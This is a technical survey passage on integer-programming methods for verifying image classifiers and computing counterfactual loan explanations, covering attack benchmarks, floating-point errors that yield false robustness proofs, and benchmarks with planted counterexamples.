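| Beam search with random choices | 8 | 4 |
| Beam search guided by bounds | 16 | 6 |
| Guided beam search and diving | 16 | 10 |
| Guided beam search and neighbourhood search | 20 | 31 |
| All parts | 20 | 32 |

Gurobi, run on the full program, found adversarial examples for 20 inputs on each network. Guided beam search alone found fewer on both, so on model B the advantage over an ordinary solver comes almost entirely from the neighbourhood search. This means gradient attacks had often come close to an adversarial example, and the solver could find one once it was given the units to reconsider.

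### How much the standard attacks missed

The main experiment used all 10,000 test images for each of eight networks. Zhang and colleagues first ran multi-target PGD and PGD with output-diversified starts, each with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts, and then AutoAttack. They used a verifier from the CROWN family to try to prove robustness for the images that these attacks did not break. They then ran Gurobi and BaB-Attack on the remaining hard instances, with a limit of one hour and eight processor cores per image. The mixed-integer program given to Gurobi used tight bounds from the same family of verifiers, so it was stronger than Tjeng and colleagues' original program.

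Models A and B classify digits, and each pixel can change by up to 0.3. Models C to F classify small colour images, and each pixel can change by up to 2/255. The times are averages over runs that finished within the hour.

| Model | Broken by standard attacks | Hard instances | Broken by Gurobi | Broken by BaB-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,576 | 47 | 20 (66 s) | 20 (36 s) |
| B | 2,271 | 616 | 20 (2,210 s) | 32 (167 s) |
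| C | 1,664 | 151 | 3 (989 s) | 3 (55 s) |
| D | 1,643 | 265 | 1 (867 s) | 1 (96 s) |
| E | 2,069 | 914 | 3 (1,852 s) | 6 (108 s) |
| F | 4,207 | 1,207 | 9 (938 s) | 26 (66 s) |

On models B and F, BaB-Attack broke more images than Gurobi and was 13 or 14 times faster on average. These averages exclude timeouts and may cover different images, so the speedup is only a rough estimate.

The counts also limit how much the standard attacks can have missed. Let $s$ be the number of images they broke, $h$ the number of hard instances and $b$ the number of hard instances that BaB-Attack broke. At least $s + b$ images are attackable, and at most $s + h$. The share that the standard attacks missed therefore lies between

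$$\frac{b}{s + b} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{h}{s + h}.$$

For model B, the standard attacks missed between $32/2{,}303 = 1.4\%$ and $616/2{,}887 = 21\%$ of the attackable images. The range is wide because most of the hard instances stayed undecided. The lower figure assumes that all the undecided instances are robust, and the upper figure assumes that all of them are attackable. For model F the range is 0.6% to 22%. It is narrowest for model A, at 1.3% to 2.9%, so the standard attacks found at least 97% of the attackable images on that network.

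The extra examples hardly change the overall result for model B. The standard attacks showed that its accuracy under attack was at most 73.6%, and BaB-Attack lowered this bound to 73.3%. The verifier had proved 67.5% of the images robust. Almost six percentage points therefore remain undecided, with images neither successfully attacked nor proved robust. This is about 18 times as much as BaB-Attack resolved.

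Running more attacks on the hard instances broke few of them. Zhang and colleagues tried six, including a setting of AutoAttack that uses more compute and a longer run of Square. Square did best, with four successes on model A and three on model B. On the other four networks, the six attacks together broke one image. Across all six networks, BaB-Attack broke 88 of the 3,200 hard instances and Gurobi broke 56.

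The other two of the eight networks left only one hard instance between them. Both had been trained to lower a proven upper bound on the loss. This made them easy to verify, as in Tjeng and colleagues' tests, even though one was a larger residual network.

Zhang and colleagues recommend running gradient attacks first and using BaB-Attack only on the images where those fail, because exploring a tree easily takes a few minutes, while a gradient attack often takes seconds. They designed BaB-Attack as part of a verifier, for networks that need a precise measure of robustness, and not for large vision models that current verifiers can't handle.

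## Counterfactual explanations computed by integer programming, 2019 to 2026

For a refused loan applicant, a counterfactual explanation is a change that would have led to approval. The integer program that finds the smallest such change encodes the network, the distance and the target label in the same way as the program that finds an image's minimum distortion. The two programs differ only in the inputs they allow. The image program allows any picture with valid pixel values, while the loan program allows only inputs that the applicant could attain.

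Someone testing an image classifier wants an input whose correct label has not changed, so that the new prediction is a mistake, whereas a loan applicant wants the new prediction to be right. An applicant who gets approved by exploiting a flaw in the classifier is no more likely to repay the loan, and may lose the approval when the bank updates its model.

Sandra Wachter and colleagues introduced counterfactual explanations in 2017 and computed them by gradient descent, minimising the distance from the original input plus a weighted penalty for the wrong label. Their method is close to Carlini and Wagner's attack and has the same weaknesses. It also treats every feature as a continuous number, which suits pixels better than features such as debts or jobs.

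### Rules about what may change

*Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) used integer programming to find changes that would get an applicant approved by a linear classifier, such as logistic regression. Linear classifiers contain no ReLUs, so the integer variables describe only the applicant's possible actions. Each feature can change only by amounts on a grid, so the program picks each change from a list. Each change on the list can have any penalty in the objective, even if the second grid step adds far more than the first. If no permitted combination of changes leads to approval, the solver proves it.

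Most of the rules apply unchanged to a neural network. Let $x_j$ be the current value of feature $j$ and $x'_j$ its new value.

| Rule | Example | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot change | Country of birth | $x'_j = x_j$ |
| Can only increase | Age | $x'_j \geq x_j$ |
| Whole numbers only | Number of debts | $x'_j \in \mathbb{Z}$ |
| Exactly one of $r$ categories | Type of employment | $o_1 + \dots + o_r = 1, \quad o_k \in \{0, 1\}$ |

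The last row describes a one-hot encoding, in which the network has one input per category, set to 1 for the category that applies and 0 for the rest. Without this constraint, a search could return someone who is 60% employed and 40% self-employed. If the network receives a count scaled to between 0 and 1, the whole-number rule applies to the original count, and a linear equation connects that count to the scaled input.

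People can also act more easily on advice that involves few changes. To limit their number, each feature gets a binary variable $g_j$ that must be 1 if the feature changes:

$$-R_j\, g_j \;\leq\; x'_j - x_j \;\leq\; R_j\, g_j, \qquad \sum_j g_j \leq s.$$

Here $R_j$ is the largest possible change to feature $j$, and $s$ is the number of features that may change. The inputs in a one-hot group share a single $g_j$ because changing jobs, for example, alters two inputs but is one action.

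Some features mix numbers with codes. For example, "months since the last missed payment" might run from 0 to 80, with −7 meaning that the person has never missed one. A solver that allowed everything from −7 to 80 could return −3, which means nothing. Russell (2019), in *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations*, introduced constraints for such features under the name "mixed polytope". One way to write the idea is

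$$x'_j = r + \sum_k v_k d_k, \qquad L\,c \leq r \leq U\,c, \qquad c + \sum_k d_k = 1,$$

where $L$ and $U$ are the ends of the ordinary range, the $v_k$ are the special codes, and $c$ and the $d_k$ are binary. If $c = 1$, the value comes from the range. Otherwise $r$ is zero and the value is one of the codes.

### Half a debt

A made-up lender approves a loan if

$$\max(0,\; 0.1 \times \text{income} - \text{debts}) \geq 1.5,$$

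with income in thousands. An applicant with an income of 30 and 2 debts scores 1, so the lender refuses. Let $a$ be a rise in income of at most 20 and $k$ the number of debts the applicant closes. Raising income by 10 costs 1 unit of effort and closing a debt costs 0.8.

The ReLU's input is $1 + 0.1a + k$, which lies between 1 and 5. The ReLU is always on and needs no binary variable, so the program is short:

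$$\min\; \frac{a}{10} + 0.8k \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0.1a + k \geq 0.5, \quad 0 \leq a \leq 20, \quad k \in \{0, 1, 2\}.$$

If $k$ could be fractional, closing debts would raise the score at a lower cost than increasing income, 0.8 per point instead of 1. The best answer would be to close half a debt at a cost of 0.4. An applicant can't close half a debt, and rounding doesn't fix this well. Rounding down leaves the applicant with a score of 1 and no loan, while rounding up means closing a whole debt at a cost of 0.8.

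The solver starts from the same relaxed answer and splits on the debts. With $k = 0$, the applicant needs 5 more in income, at a cost of 0.5. With $k \geq 1$, the cost is at least 0.8, so the solver discards that branch. The optimum is therefore to earn 5 more, at a cost almost 40% lower than that of the rounded answer.

This applicant may be unable to earn more, so a second suggestion is useful. Russell's method produces diverse answers within the same framework, and Bilkhoo, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *CONFEX*, describe the general approach: solve the program again with a constraint that blocks or penalises answers similar to the earlier ones. If an earlier answer changed the set of features $A$, one such cut is

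$$\sum_{j \in A} g_j \leq |A| - 1,$$

which forces at least one of those features to stay as it is. Here $A$ contains only income, so the cut freezes income and the next answer is to close one debt. After a second cut freezes the debts too, the program has no solution, which proves that there is no third kind of answer.

A weaker cut that excluded only the exact combination of $g$ values would fail, because the solver could set the debts' $g$ to 1, leave the debts unchanged and return the first answer again.

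### Neural networks: coverage, distance and time

For neural networks, the ReLU encoding is added to these constraints. *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (Karimi, Barthe and colleagues, 2019) used an SMT solver instead, narrowing down the shortest distance with repeated yes-or-no queries. *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations* (Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues, 2020) used mixed-integer programming. On datasets about income, reoffending and credit, it reports finding a counterfactual for every individual at a provably near-optimal distance, in times comparable to gradient-based methods.

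Pal, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) report in *DASH* that those networks had at most about 18,000 weights and biases, and they tested the same approach on deeper ones. They trained networks with layers of 64 ReLUs on four datasets and gave Gurobi four threads and 60 seconds per person. Their own heuristic, also called DASH, ran on one thread. For each depth, the table covers 600 searches for the smallest $L_1$ change, and Gurobi's times include unfinished searches.

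| Depth | Solver found an answer | Solver proved it nearest | Median time, solver | Median time, DASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.7% | 94.5% | 2.0 s | 0.03 s |
| 4 | 81.0% | 46.8% | 60 s | 0.05 s |
| 8 | 35.5% | 31.5% | 60 s | 0.07 s |

At depth 2, the solver found a permitted change that would help 598 of the 600 people and proved that none existed for the other two. So Mohammadi and colleagues' coverage result held for shallow networks, but not at depth 8 within a minute.

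These figures come from a version that repeatedly checks whether a counterfactual exists within a given distance, adjusting the distance each time. At depth 8, the version that minimises the distance directly found counterfactuals for about 2% of the people in one dataset and almost none in the other three. Tjeng and Tedrake had gained speed by making the distance the objective, but repeated checks worked better here, probably because a tight distance limit makes more ReLUs stable.

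DASH begins with changes to a single feature, including every permitted switch of category, and then follows gradients from the most promising results. From each of these points, it also extends the local linear function as if it held everywhere and estimates how far the original input would have to move along the gradient to reach the target label. The search runs for at most ten rounds and keeps up to 16 points that have not yet reached the target. All points obey the applicant's constraints. Finally, DASH moves the continuous features of the best answer as far back towards their original values as possible while keeping the target label.

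Pal and colleagues measured how far each heuristic overshoots the optimum in searches where a solver had proved it. The next table covers the 1,071 such searches under $L_1$. Wachter is the gradient method from 2017, and FAB is the boundary attack from AutoAttack. PGD ran with a shrinking distance limit. NICE copies values from the nearest training example that has the target label, and DiCE is a gradient method designed to produce diverse answers.

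| Method | Valid answers | Within 5% of the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| DASH | 1,071 | 99.0% |
| Wachter | 1,055 | 76.8% |
| FAB | 426 | 39.6% |
| PGD | 1,059 | 30.7% |
| NICE | 1,062 | 21.3% |
| DiCE | 1,062 | 5.7% |

FAB came within 5% in 424 of the 426 cases where its answer was valid. It failed in the other cases because it did not account for the restrictions on which features could change, and its answers often violated them. On images of handwritten 3s and 8s, where any pixel may change, the ranking reversed. FAB came within 5% of the best known distance for at least 97% of the images under each of three norms, and DASH for 45% to 61%. A method that works well as an attack may therefore work poorly for finding advice, and vice versa.

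Across all three norms, DASH came within 1% of the optimum in 82.7% of the 3,448 searches with a proven optimum. Those 3,448 make up 64% of the searches at depths 2, 4 and 8 and are probably the easier ones, so DASH may come this close less often on the rest. DASH also cannot prove that someone has no way to get approved. Pal and colleagues suggest combining its answers with proven lower bounds.

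### When the nearest answer is unrealistic

A more basic objection to seeking the nearest counterfactual is that minimising distance alone often produces one that resembles an adversarial example, as Bilkhoo and colleagues point out. The nearest counterfactual lies on the border between two labels, possibly in a region with no real applicants, where the network has learned little about who repays.

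One remedy is to charge more for unusual changes. Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues (2020), in *DACE*, minimise a cost with two parts:

$$(x' - x)^{\top} C^{-1} (x' - x) \;+\; \lambda\, q(x').$$

The first part is the squared Mahalanobis distance, where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the data. Suppose income and savings have a correlation of 0.9. Raising both by one standard deviation gives a squared distance of about 1.05, while raising income alone gives 5.26, because few people have high incomes and low savings. Minimizing this distance therefore favors the more realistic change even though it involves more features, which can conflict with a limit on the number of changes.

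The second part, weighted by $\lambda$, is the local outlier factor, which measures how isolated the new point is compared with its neighbours. A linear program cannot contain the squared distance, so a substitute built from absolute values replaces it.

The extra terms in DACE make the program larger. In *FOCUS*, Lucic, Oosterhuis and colleagues (2019) tried DACE on 12 classifiers made of decision trees, using the free version of CPLEX. Six of the classifiers were too large for that version. On the other six, DACE produced answers for only some of the test cases.

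CONFEX uses a constraint instead of a cost. It builds on conformal prediction, a method that replaces a classifier's single label with a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The method needs $n$ labelled examples that were not used for training. For each, it computes how far the correct label $y$ falls behind its strongest rival:

$$s(x, y) = \max_{j \neq y} z_j(x) - z_y(x).$$

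For a probability of $1 - \alpha$, the threshold $q$ is the $\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$-th smallest of these scores. The set for a new input contains every label whose score is at most $q$. A counterfactual is acceptable only if its set contains the target label $t$ and nothing else:

$$s(x', t) \leq q, \qquad s(x', j) > q \;\text{ for every } j \neq t.$$

The scores are differences between logits, so the mixed-integer program can include them. With two labels and a positive $q$, the condition only requires the target's logit to exceed the other label's by more than $q$, a safety margin whose size is determined from data.

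The 90% guarantee applies to people drawn from the same population as the labelled examples, but the solver searches for the nearest input that meets its constraints, so a margin alone doesn't make the answer realistic. CONFEX keeps answers close to real cases by dividing the input space into small regions and computing a separate $q$ in each. A point too far from the labelled examples in its region gets an infinite $q$, so its set contains every label and the solver must reject it.

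Bilkhoo and colleagues tested this on networks with 50 hidden units, using the plain minimum-distance program as a baseline. They set the target probability to 90%. They measured plausibility by averaging the results of an outlier test that scores a typical point +1 and an outlier −1.

| Program | Housing: distance | Housing: plausibility | Credit: distance | Credit: plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
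| Minimum distance | 0.02 | 0.38 | 1.69 | 0.50 |
| One threshold everywhere | 0.03 | 0.36 | 1.83 | 0.23 |
| Separate regional thresholds | 0.21 | 0.72 | 2.58 | 1.00 |

On the housing data, the share of typical answers rose from 69% to 86%, but the required change became ten times as large. A single threshold did not help on either dataset, which suggests that staying close to real cases matters more than a confident prediction.

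The size of the regions also matters. The table shows the size that gave the best plausibility. Bilkhoo and colleagues also checked the probability using real test cases instead of counterfactuals. On the housing data, the single threshold fell about 19 percentage points short of the 90% target. The smallest regions met the target, but regions four times as wide missed it by about 21 points.

On the credit data, the minimum-distance program found a valid counterfactual for every applicant. Wachter's method found one for 84% of applicants, and ECCCo, a gradient method that also uses conformal prediction, for 79%. However, the valid counterfactuals from Wachter's method scored 0.77 for plausibility, compared with 0.50 for those from the minimum-distance program. Solving that program to optimality doesn't ensure plausible answers because its objective doesn't include plausibility.

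### Answers that survive retraining

An applicant may spend a year making the changes in a counterfactual explanation, and the bank may retrain its network in the meantime. The nearest counterfactual is especially likely to fail on the retrained network because it only just reaches the target label, and it can fail even if the bank has no new data. Vidal and Ferry describe how many models can be almost equally accurate while relying on different features, and Leofante and colleagues (2023) found that counterfactuals for one neural network often fail on a comparable one.

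Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Robust and Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks via Robust Optimisation*, look for the nearest answer that survives every change to the weights and biases up to a given size. There are infinitely many such changes, so the method alternates between two problems:

1. Find the nearest plausible answer that every network on a list accepts. At first, the list contains only the original network.
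2. Among all the permitted changes to the network, find the one that gives this answer the lowest score.
3. If the changed network still accepts the answer, stop. Otherwise add that network to the list and return to step 1.

Suppose retraining could move the made-up lender's income weight from 0.1 to anything between 0.09 and 0.11. The first answer is to earn 5 more. The worst change lowers the weight to 0.09, which reduces the score to $0.09 \times 35 - 2 = 1.15$, so the lender would refuse. The method adds this second network to its list, and the applicant would then have to earn 8.9 more, at a cost of 0.89, or close one debt, at a cost of 0.8. Closing a debt is now the best answer, and its lowest possible score is $0.09 \times 30 - 1 = 1.7$, which is enough for approval, so the method stops. Protection against retraining raises the cost from 0.5 to 0.8 and changes the advice from earning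 more to closing a debt.

Marzari, Leofante and colleagues (2024) proved in *Rigorous Probabilistic Guarantees for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* that deciding whether a counterfactual remains valid under all plausible changes to a network is NP-complete. They proposed a faster method that gives a probabilistic guarantee instead.

A limit on changes to the weights covers only retraining that keeps the weights close to their earlier values. Training again from random starting weights can produce a network with very different weights that makes similar predictions. Even swapping two hidden units within a layer, along with their connections, can change the weights a lot without changing any prediction.

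Rambau and Richter (2025), in *Towards Robust Adversarial Examples for Deep Neural Networks*, compared both kinds of retraining on small images of clothing. They extended Fischetti and Jo's program to several networks at once. All the networks receive the same altered image, and the target label must win in each:

$$z^{(i)}_t(x') \geq (1 + \gamma)\, z^{(i)}_j(x') \quad \text{for every } j \neq t \text{ and every network } i.$$

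Each network needs its own copy of the ReLU variables, so adding ten networks multiplies the number of binary variables by 11 if all their ReLUs are unstable. In one version, Rambau and Richter made the extra networks by applying small random changes to the original's weights. In the other, they trained networks from scratch on the same data and kept those whose predictions were close enough to the original's on a sample of images.

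Ordinary adversarial examples already survived the small random changes, so the first version added little. Only the second version produced examples that survived full retraining, and it needed surprisingly few extra networks. An attacker who knows the training data and method could therefore use it against a network whose weights are secret. For an applicant, it suggests testing advice on independently trained networks as well as slightly altered copies. However, the solver's proof covers only the networks in the program, while Jiang and colleagues' guarantee covers every network within their limit.

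### A guarantee for more than one point

Advice can also fail because the applicant's other circumstances change. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) computes explanations that specify which features to change, which must stay the same, and which may take any value.

Suppose the made-up lender's customers have incomes from 15 to 50. If the applicant closes one debt, approval requires an income of at least 25, so the explanation must hold income fixed. Closing both debts is a larger change, but the score is then at least $0.1 \times 15 = 1.5$ for any income in the range, so the explanation doesn't need to hold income fixed.

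The method starts with a point that has a different label and tries to return each feature to its original value. Each time, the solver checks whether some input could still have a different label. The features that cannot be returned are the ones to change. The method then frees the remaining features one at a time, and the solver checks whether any value of the freed features could undo the new prediction. The number of checks grows linearly with the number of features, though each check can be hard to solve.

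Ignatiev and colleagues tested this on 3,755 predictions from 21 datasets, using networks with hidden layers of 16 and 8 ReLUs. Gurobi took 0.31 seconds on average to solve all the queries for one explanation. The explanations changed 2.1 features on average, about the same as DiCE's, compared with 9.8 for Growing Spheres, which samples at increasing distances, and 20.1 for Wachter's method. Growing Spheres failed to return a valid answer for 63 of the predictions, and Wachter's method failed for 398.

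The method guarantees that no smaller subset of the features it selects would be enough to change the prediction, but a different set of features could be smaller and still work. In about a fifth of the cases, DiCE's answer changed fewer features. The method also doesn't account for the size of the changes, so an explanation might change only a person's income, but by an unrealistic amount. Another call to the solver can reduce the size of the change.

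The guaranteed regions were narrow. The datasets averaged 27 features, and an explanation held an average of 20.6 fixed besides the two it changed, so only a few were free to vary. Moving the counterfactual further from the decision boundary reduced the average number of fixed features to 19.3.

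## Rounding errors and examples that fail on the deployed network, 2020 to 2026

The guarantee of a complete method assumes exact arithmetic. Real solvers work to a tolerance, deployed networks round the result of almost every operation, and image files store only whole-number pixel values. As a result, a solver can return an adversarial example that the deployed network classifies correctly. It can also return a proof of robustness for a perturbation set that contains an adversarial example.

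### Solver tolerances and leaking binary variables

General MIP solvers calculate in floating point, so they have to accept solutions that violate constraints slightly. By default, Gurobi allows a solution to violate a constraint by up to $10^{-6}$ and an integer variable to differ from a whole number by up to $10^{-5}$ (*Tolerances and User-Scaling*, Gurobi manual).

A big-M constraint multiplies the solver's integrality tolerance by $M$. When a ReLU is off, its binary variable $a$ is zero, and the constraint $y \leq M a$ should force its output $y$ to zero. But the solver accepts $a = 10^{-5}$ as zero, and if $M = 10^6$ this allows $y = 10$.

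In the worked network, this leak can produce a false adversarial example without changing the input. At $(0.6, 0.5)$ the second ReLU is off and B is 0.1. With $M = 10^6$, the solver may set $h_2 = 10$, which raises B to 20.1, above A's 0.55. Replacing $M$ with the correct upper bound of 0.3 limits $h_2$ to 0.000003 under the same tolerance, so tight bounds make the answer more accurate as well as faster to find.

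Gurobi's *IntegralityFocus* calls this leak a "trickle flow" and describes a setting meant to reduce it. A smaller tolerance also reduces the leak but can't eliminate it. Indicator constraints, which need no $M$, can be more accurate but often take longer to solve.

The leak only adds solutions that the real network doesn't have, so by itself it can't cause a false proof, but rounding elsewhere can. The solver computes the bound for each case through many rounded operations, and if the result is slightly too low, it may discard that case even though it contains an adversarial example. Rounding can also make the bounds on a ReLU's input slightly too narrow, which excludes inputs that the program should have covered.

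Both tolerances are absolute, so the scale of the logits matters. Multiplying every logit by $10^{-7}$ changes no prediction, but it turns a margin of 0.5 into $5 \times 10^{-8}$, well below what the solver can distinguish from zero. Near such limits, whether the solver reports that a solution exists can depend on whether it simplified the program first. Gurobi's example is a program that requires $x \leq 0$ and $x \geq 10^{-10}$, which has no exact solution, although $x = 0$ is acceptable within the tolerance.

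### The order of additions

A double-precision number has 53 binary digits, so it can't represent odd numbers above $2^{53}$. Adding 1 to $2^{53}$ gives $2^{53}$ after rounding, and so does adding another 1. Adding the two 1s together first, then adding the result to $2^{53}$, gives $2^{53} + 2$, which is correct. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of the additions.

Most networks use single precision, which keeps 24 binary digits, and each unit may add hundreds of products. The software library sets the order of addition according to the processor and the algorithm. Rounding makes the sum depend on that order, so the same weights and input can give slightly different logits on two machines.

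Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, compared five ways PyTorch can compute a convolution and found differences after the first layer. They also found that when they changed a single pixel by up to one millionth, the logits fluctuated irregularly, even though no ReLU switched on or off and so the network should have been exactly linear over that range.

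### Pixels with 256 values

A solver treats each pixel as a continuous number, but an 8-bit image allows only the values $0, 1/255, 2/255, \dots, 1$, so the rounding needed to save an adversarial image can change each pixel by up to about 0.002.

Rounding can remove the error. If the two inputs of the worked network were pixels, the nearest input that changes the label, $(0.4125, 0.6875)$, would have intensities of about 105.2 and 175.3 out of 255. Rounding them to 105 and 175 gives $B = 0.549$, just below A's 0.55, so the classifier is correct again.

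A correct proof for the continuous box also covers every 8-bit image in it. But when the solver finds an adversarial example, the box may contain none that an 8-bit image file can store. Requiring $255x'_j$ to be a whole number limits the search to images that can be stored, but adds an integer variable for every pixel.

### Wrong proofs for chosen images

Jia and Rinard looked for false proofs of robustness from Tjeng and colleagues' program, which they ran with the Gurobi solver on a digit classifier and a colour-image classifier. Rounding errors are usually too small to matter on ordinary images, so they darkened each image until the solver could only just prove its classification robust. They then made tiny random changes to the worst input the solver had found, staying within the perturbation set, until the actual network misclassified it.

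Tests of 32 images from each dataset on the five PyTorch implementations produced adversarial examples that contradicted the proof in 82 of 320 cases, 16 with digits and 66 with colour images. The implementation with the largest rounding errors, which used a fast graphics-processor method called Winograd convolution, failed in half of its 64 cases.

The solver could only just prove these images robust, so the failures are weak evidence of how often a proof for an unmodified test image is wrong, but they matter when someone can choose the input. CROWN, the incomplete bound-propagation method, proved 29 of the 32 original digits robust but none of the darkened ones, because its bounds were too loose to prove such borderline cases. Jia and Rinard could also make CROWN produce a wrong proof, but only by designing the network's weights.

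An obvious precaution is to prove robustness for $\epsilon = 0.1$ and claim it only for 0.09999. Jia and Rinard warn that this guarantees nothing, because nobody has shown that the solver's error is smaller than the difference. They discuss three sounder remedies:

- A solver could use exact fractions. The bounds in the program would have to be exact too, and the proof would apply only to a network that also ran in exact arithmetic.
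- A solver could always round in the cautious direction and allow for the network's own rounding. This should take less computation, but a proof would hold only for a particular way of running the network.
- The network itself could use coarse numbers. If all activations are multiples of $s_0$ and all weights are multiples of $s_1$, every exact sum is a multiple of $s_0 s_1$. As long as the rounding error is less than half of that, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact sum.

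The last remedy suits processors that support only integer arithmetic. Mistry, Saha and Biswas, in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, encode the bit-by-bit behaviour of quantized networks as a mixed-integer program, so the solver works on the same computation the device performs.

### Networks designed to pass

Errors can be much larger when the person submitting a network wants to deceive the verifier. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built networks in which very large numbers cancel and leave a small but decisive remainder. Whether the remainder survives depends on the order of the additions, and in their small test networks it survived in the deployed network but not in the solver.

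Zombori and colleagues tested Tjeng and colleagues' method with Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK. For every setting of the basic design, all three solvers wrongly reported that no adversarial example existed. They then added a component of this design to one of the digit classifiers that Tjeng and colleagues had verified. It acted as a hidden switch that changed the label of any image containing a certain small pattern. Adding the pattern to any test image kept it within the permitted distance, so the true share of images that could be misclassified was 100%. The verifier reported 4.38%, the same as for the original network.

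Zombori and colleagues propose adding a very small random amount to every weight before verification. A relative change of up to one part in a billion left the original classifier's accuracy and verified error rate unchanged but upset the exact cancellation. In about half of the altered networks, the switch stopped working. In one where it still worked, the verifier found the problem for 98.3% of the test images. They suggest approving the altered network instead of the original, so that the result is safe in either case. They offer this only as a defence against their own attack and expect other attacks to exist.

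Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested both ordinary and tampered networks. The verifier, which is not a MIP solver, calculates a limit on how fast the margins can change with distance and compares that limit with the margin at the given image. It uses exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of correctness, but it assumes that the network computes without rounding.

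For three ordinarily trained image classifiers, Murray ran PGD around every image that the verifier had certified as robust. When the search was limited to 8-bit images within the standard distance, it found no false proofs. With arbitrary single-precision inputs, it found them only at distances of about $2 \times 10^{-6}$ or less. Murray then altered the weights to enlarge the rounding errors, which lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. The same search now found 24, 204 and 370 false proofs on the three networks, or 0.25%, 2.5% and 7.9% of the certified images, though PGD may have missed others.

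To account for rounding errors, Murray calculates how far they can move the logits anywhere in the perturbation set and requires that much extra margin. The new verifier rejected all of the false proofs. It took milliseconds per image on ordinary networks and lost few valid proofs, except on the colour-image classifier. It produced no proofs for the tampered networks.

### When the verifier doesn't know the machine

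Some verifiers based on bound propagation allow for their own rounding errors by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so the range always contains the exact result. In 2025, Attila Szász and colleagues pointed out that this isn't enough, because the deployed network doesn't produce the exact result. They built classifiers that behave normally in exact arithmetic but switch their labels on a machine with a particular precision or order of operations. These classifiers misled every sound verifier they knew of.

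For example, in the earlier sum, a verifier that adds the two 1s first gets a range containing only $2^{53} + 2$. That range is correct for the exact sum, but a machine that adds in another order gets $2^{53}$, which lies outside it.

A verifier therefore has to cover every order in which the deployed machine might add the terms of a sum. Zombori and colleagues had noted that the number of possible orders can grow exponentially when many processors share a sum. Slides from Continental (2026) report that an interval-based verifier and a symbolic one can cover all these orders and detect the hidden behaviour. These results are still to be published.

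Another approach is to verify the code that runs the network, since that code fixes the precision and order of the arithmetic operations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tests whether general software verification tools can handle such code, after earlier attempts gave mixed results.

### Checking an example and checking a proof

Anyone can check a reported adversarial example by saving it in the format the deployed system accepts, running the network on it once and looking at the label. This check works regardless of how the solver found the example or how much it rounded. A robustness proof covers infinitely many inputs in a continuous perturbation set, so no number of test runs can confirm it.

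A proof can, however, come with evidence that a simpler program can check. In the worked network at $\epsilon = 0.15$, adding one constraint to twice another showed that B is at most 0.4. A reader needs only the multipliers 1 and 2 to repeat the calculation in exact fractions. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proposes storing such multipliers for every case that a solver discards. Checking one case takes time proportional to the number of nonzero entries in the constraints and the length of the fractions. The solver can then use rounded arithmetic, because a wrong multiplier would fail the check. But a long search can discard many thousands of cases, and the checked proof still applies to a network that computes without rounding.

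### The 2026 rule for counterexamples

Ladner and colleagues explain that when two tools disagree in the annual verification competition, the tool that claims a violation has the burden of proof, because only that tool can produce evidence the organisers can check.

Under the tolerance used before 2026, two tools could give contradictory answers and both count as correct, one for the original specification and the other for a loosened one. In the worked network, if the specification allows changes of up to 0.18749, B reaches at most 0.54996, so A always wins and a proof of robustness is correct. But if B may fall short by 0.0001, the input where it reaches 0.54996 counts as a counterexample. Loosening the input limits by 0.0001 would even admit inputs where B really wins.

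Under the 2026 rule, the input must obey its limits exactly. An output that meets the specification only to within 0.0001 earns full points but can't overturn a proof. In the example, both tools would still score, but the near miss would no longer count against the proof. The rule keeps this tolerance because a valid counterexample may give a slightly different output when the organisers run the network in a fixed version of ONNX Runtime. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise because the organisers' run also rounds. An input extremely close to a tie could overturn a proof that is correct in exact arithmetic.

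### Planting counterexamples to catch false proofs

Comparing verifiers' results exposes a false proof only if one of them finds a counterexample. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every instance of one benchmark, and the other tools found no counterexamples. The proofs were later found to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, made test cases with known answers by training counterexamples into the networks. Each of the 26 small networks takes 10 to 75 input values and has two labels. For ten random inputs per network, they picked a point near a corner of the perturbation set and trained the network both to misclassify that point by a margin of about 0.01 and to resist PGD everywhere else. Another ten inputs per network had no planted counterexample, so that developers could not assume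 that every proof was wrong.

They then attacked the finished networks with AutoAttack and with PGD, using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and threw out every planted counterexample for which an attack succeeded. This left 206 of the 260. On two networks where they measured the distance, these points were on average less than 0.001 from correctly classified inputs, so the misclassified regions are probably tiny.

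Tests of four verifiers, with a limit of 100 seconds per instance, exposed false proofs in three:

| Verifier | Networks | False proofs |
|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | Two with average pooling | 10 of 10 |
| NeuralSAT | The same two | 10 of 10 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | One with smooth units, two vision transformers | 29 of 30 |

The first two rows are for the versions that branch on hidden units. Both tools used the same library to compute bounds. It assumed that pooling windows never overlap and gave wrong bounds without a warning when they did. Its developers fixed the error after seeing the test cases. Marabou's developers suspected a fault in how their program used Gurobi, but the exact cause remains unknown. Neither PyRAT (the fourth verifier) nor the 2024 version of Marabou gave any false proofs.

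None of the tools gave a false proof for the ReLU networks without pooling or attention. This is only moderate evidence that the tools are sound. A tool that runs out of time can't give a wrong answer, and the tools often failed to prove even the instances without a planted counterexample. The benchmark is also better at exposing programming errors than rounding errors, since its margin of 0.01 is far larger than the rounding error of an ordinary network.

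SoundnessBench became part of the competition in 2025. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every instance in that version has a counterexample, so any reported proof probably indicates a bug. Developers knew this in advance, although the original design used a mixture of instances to prevent that.

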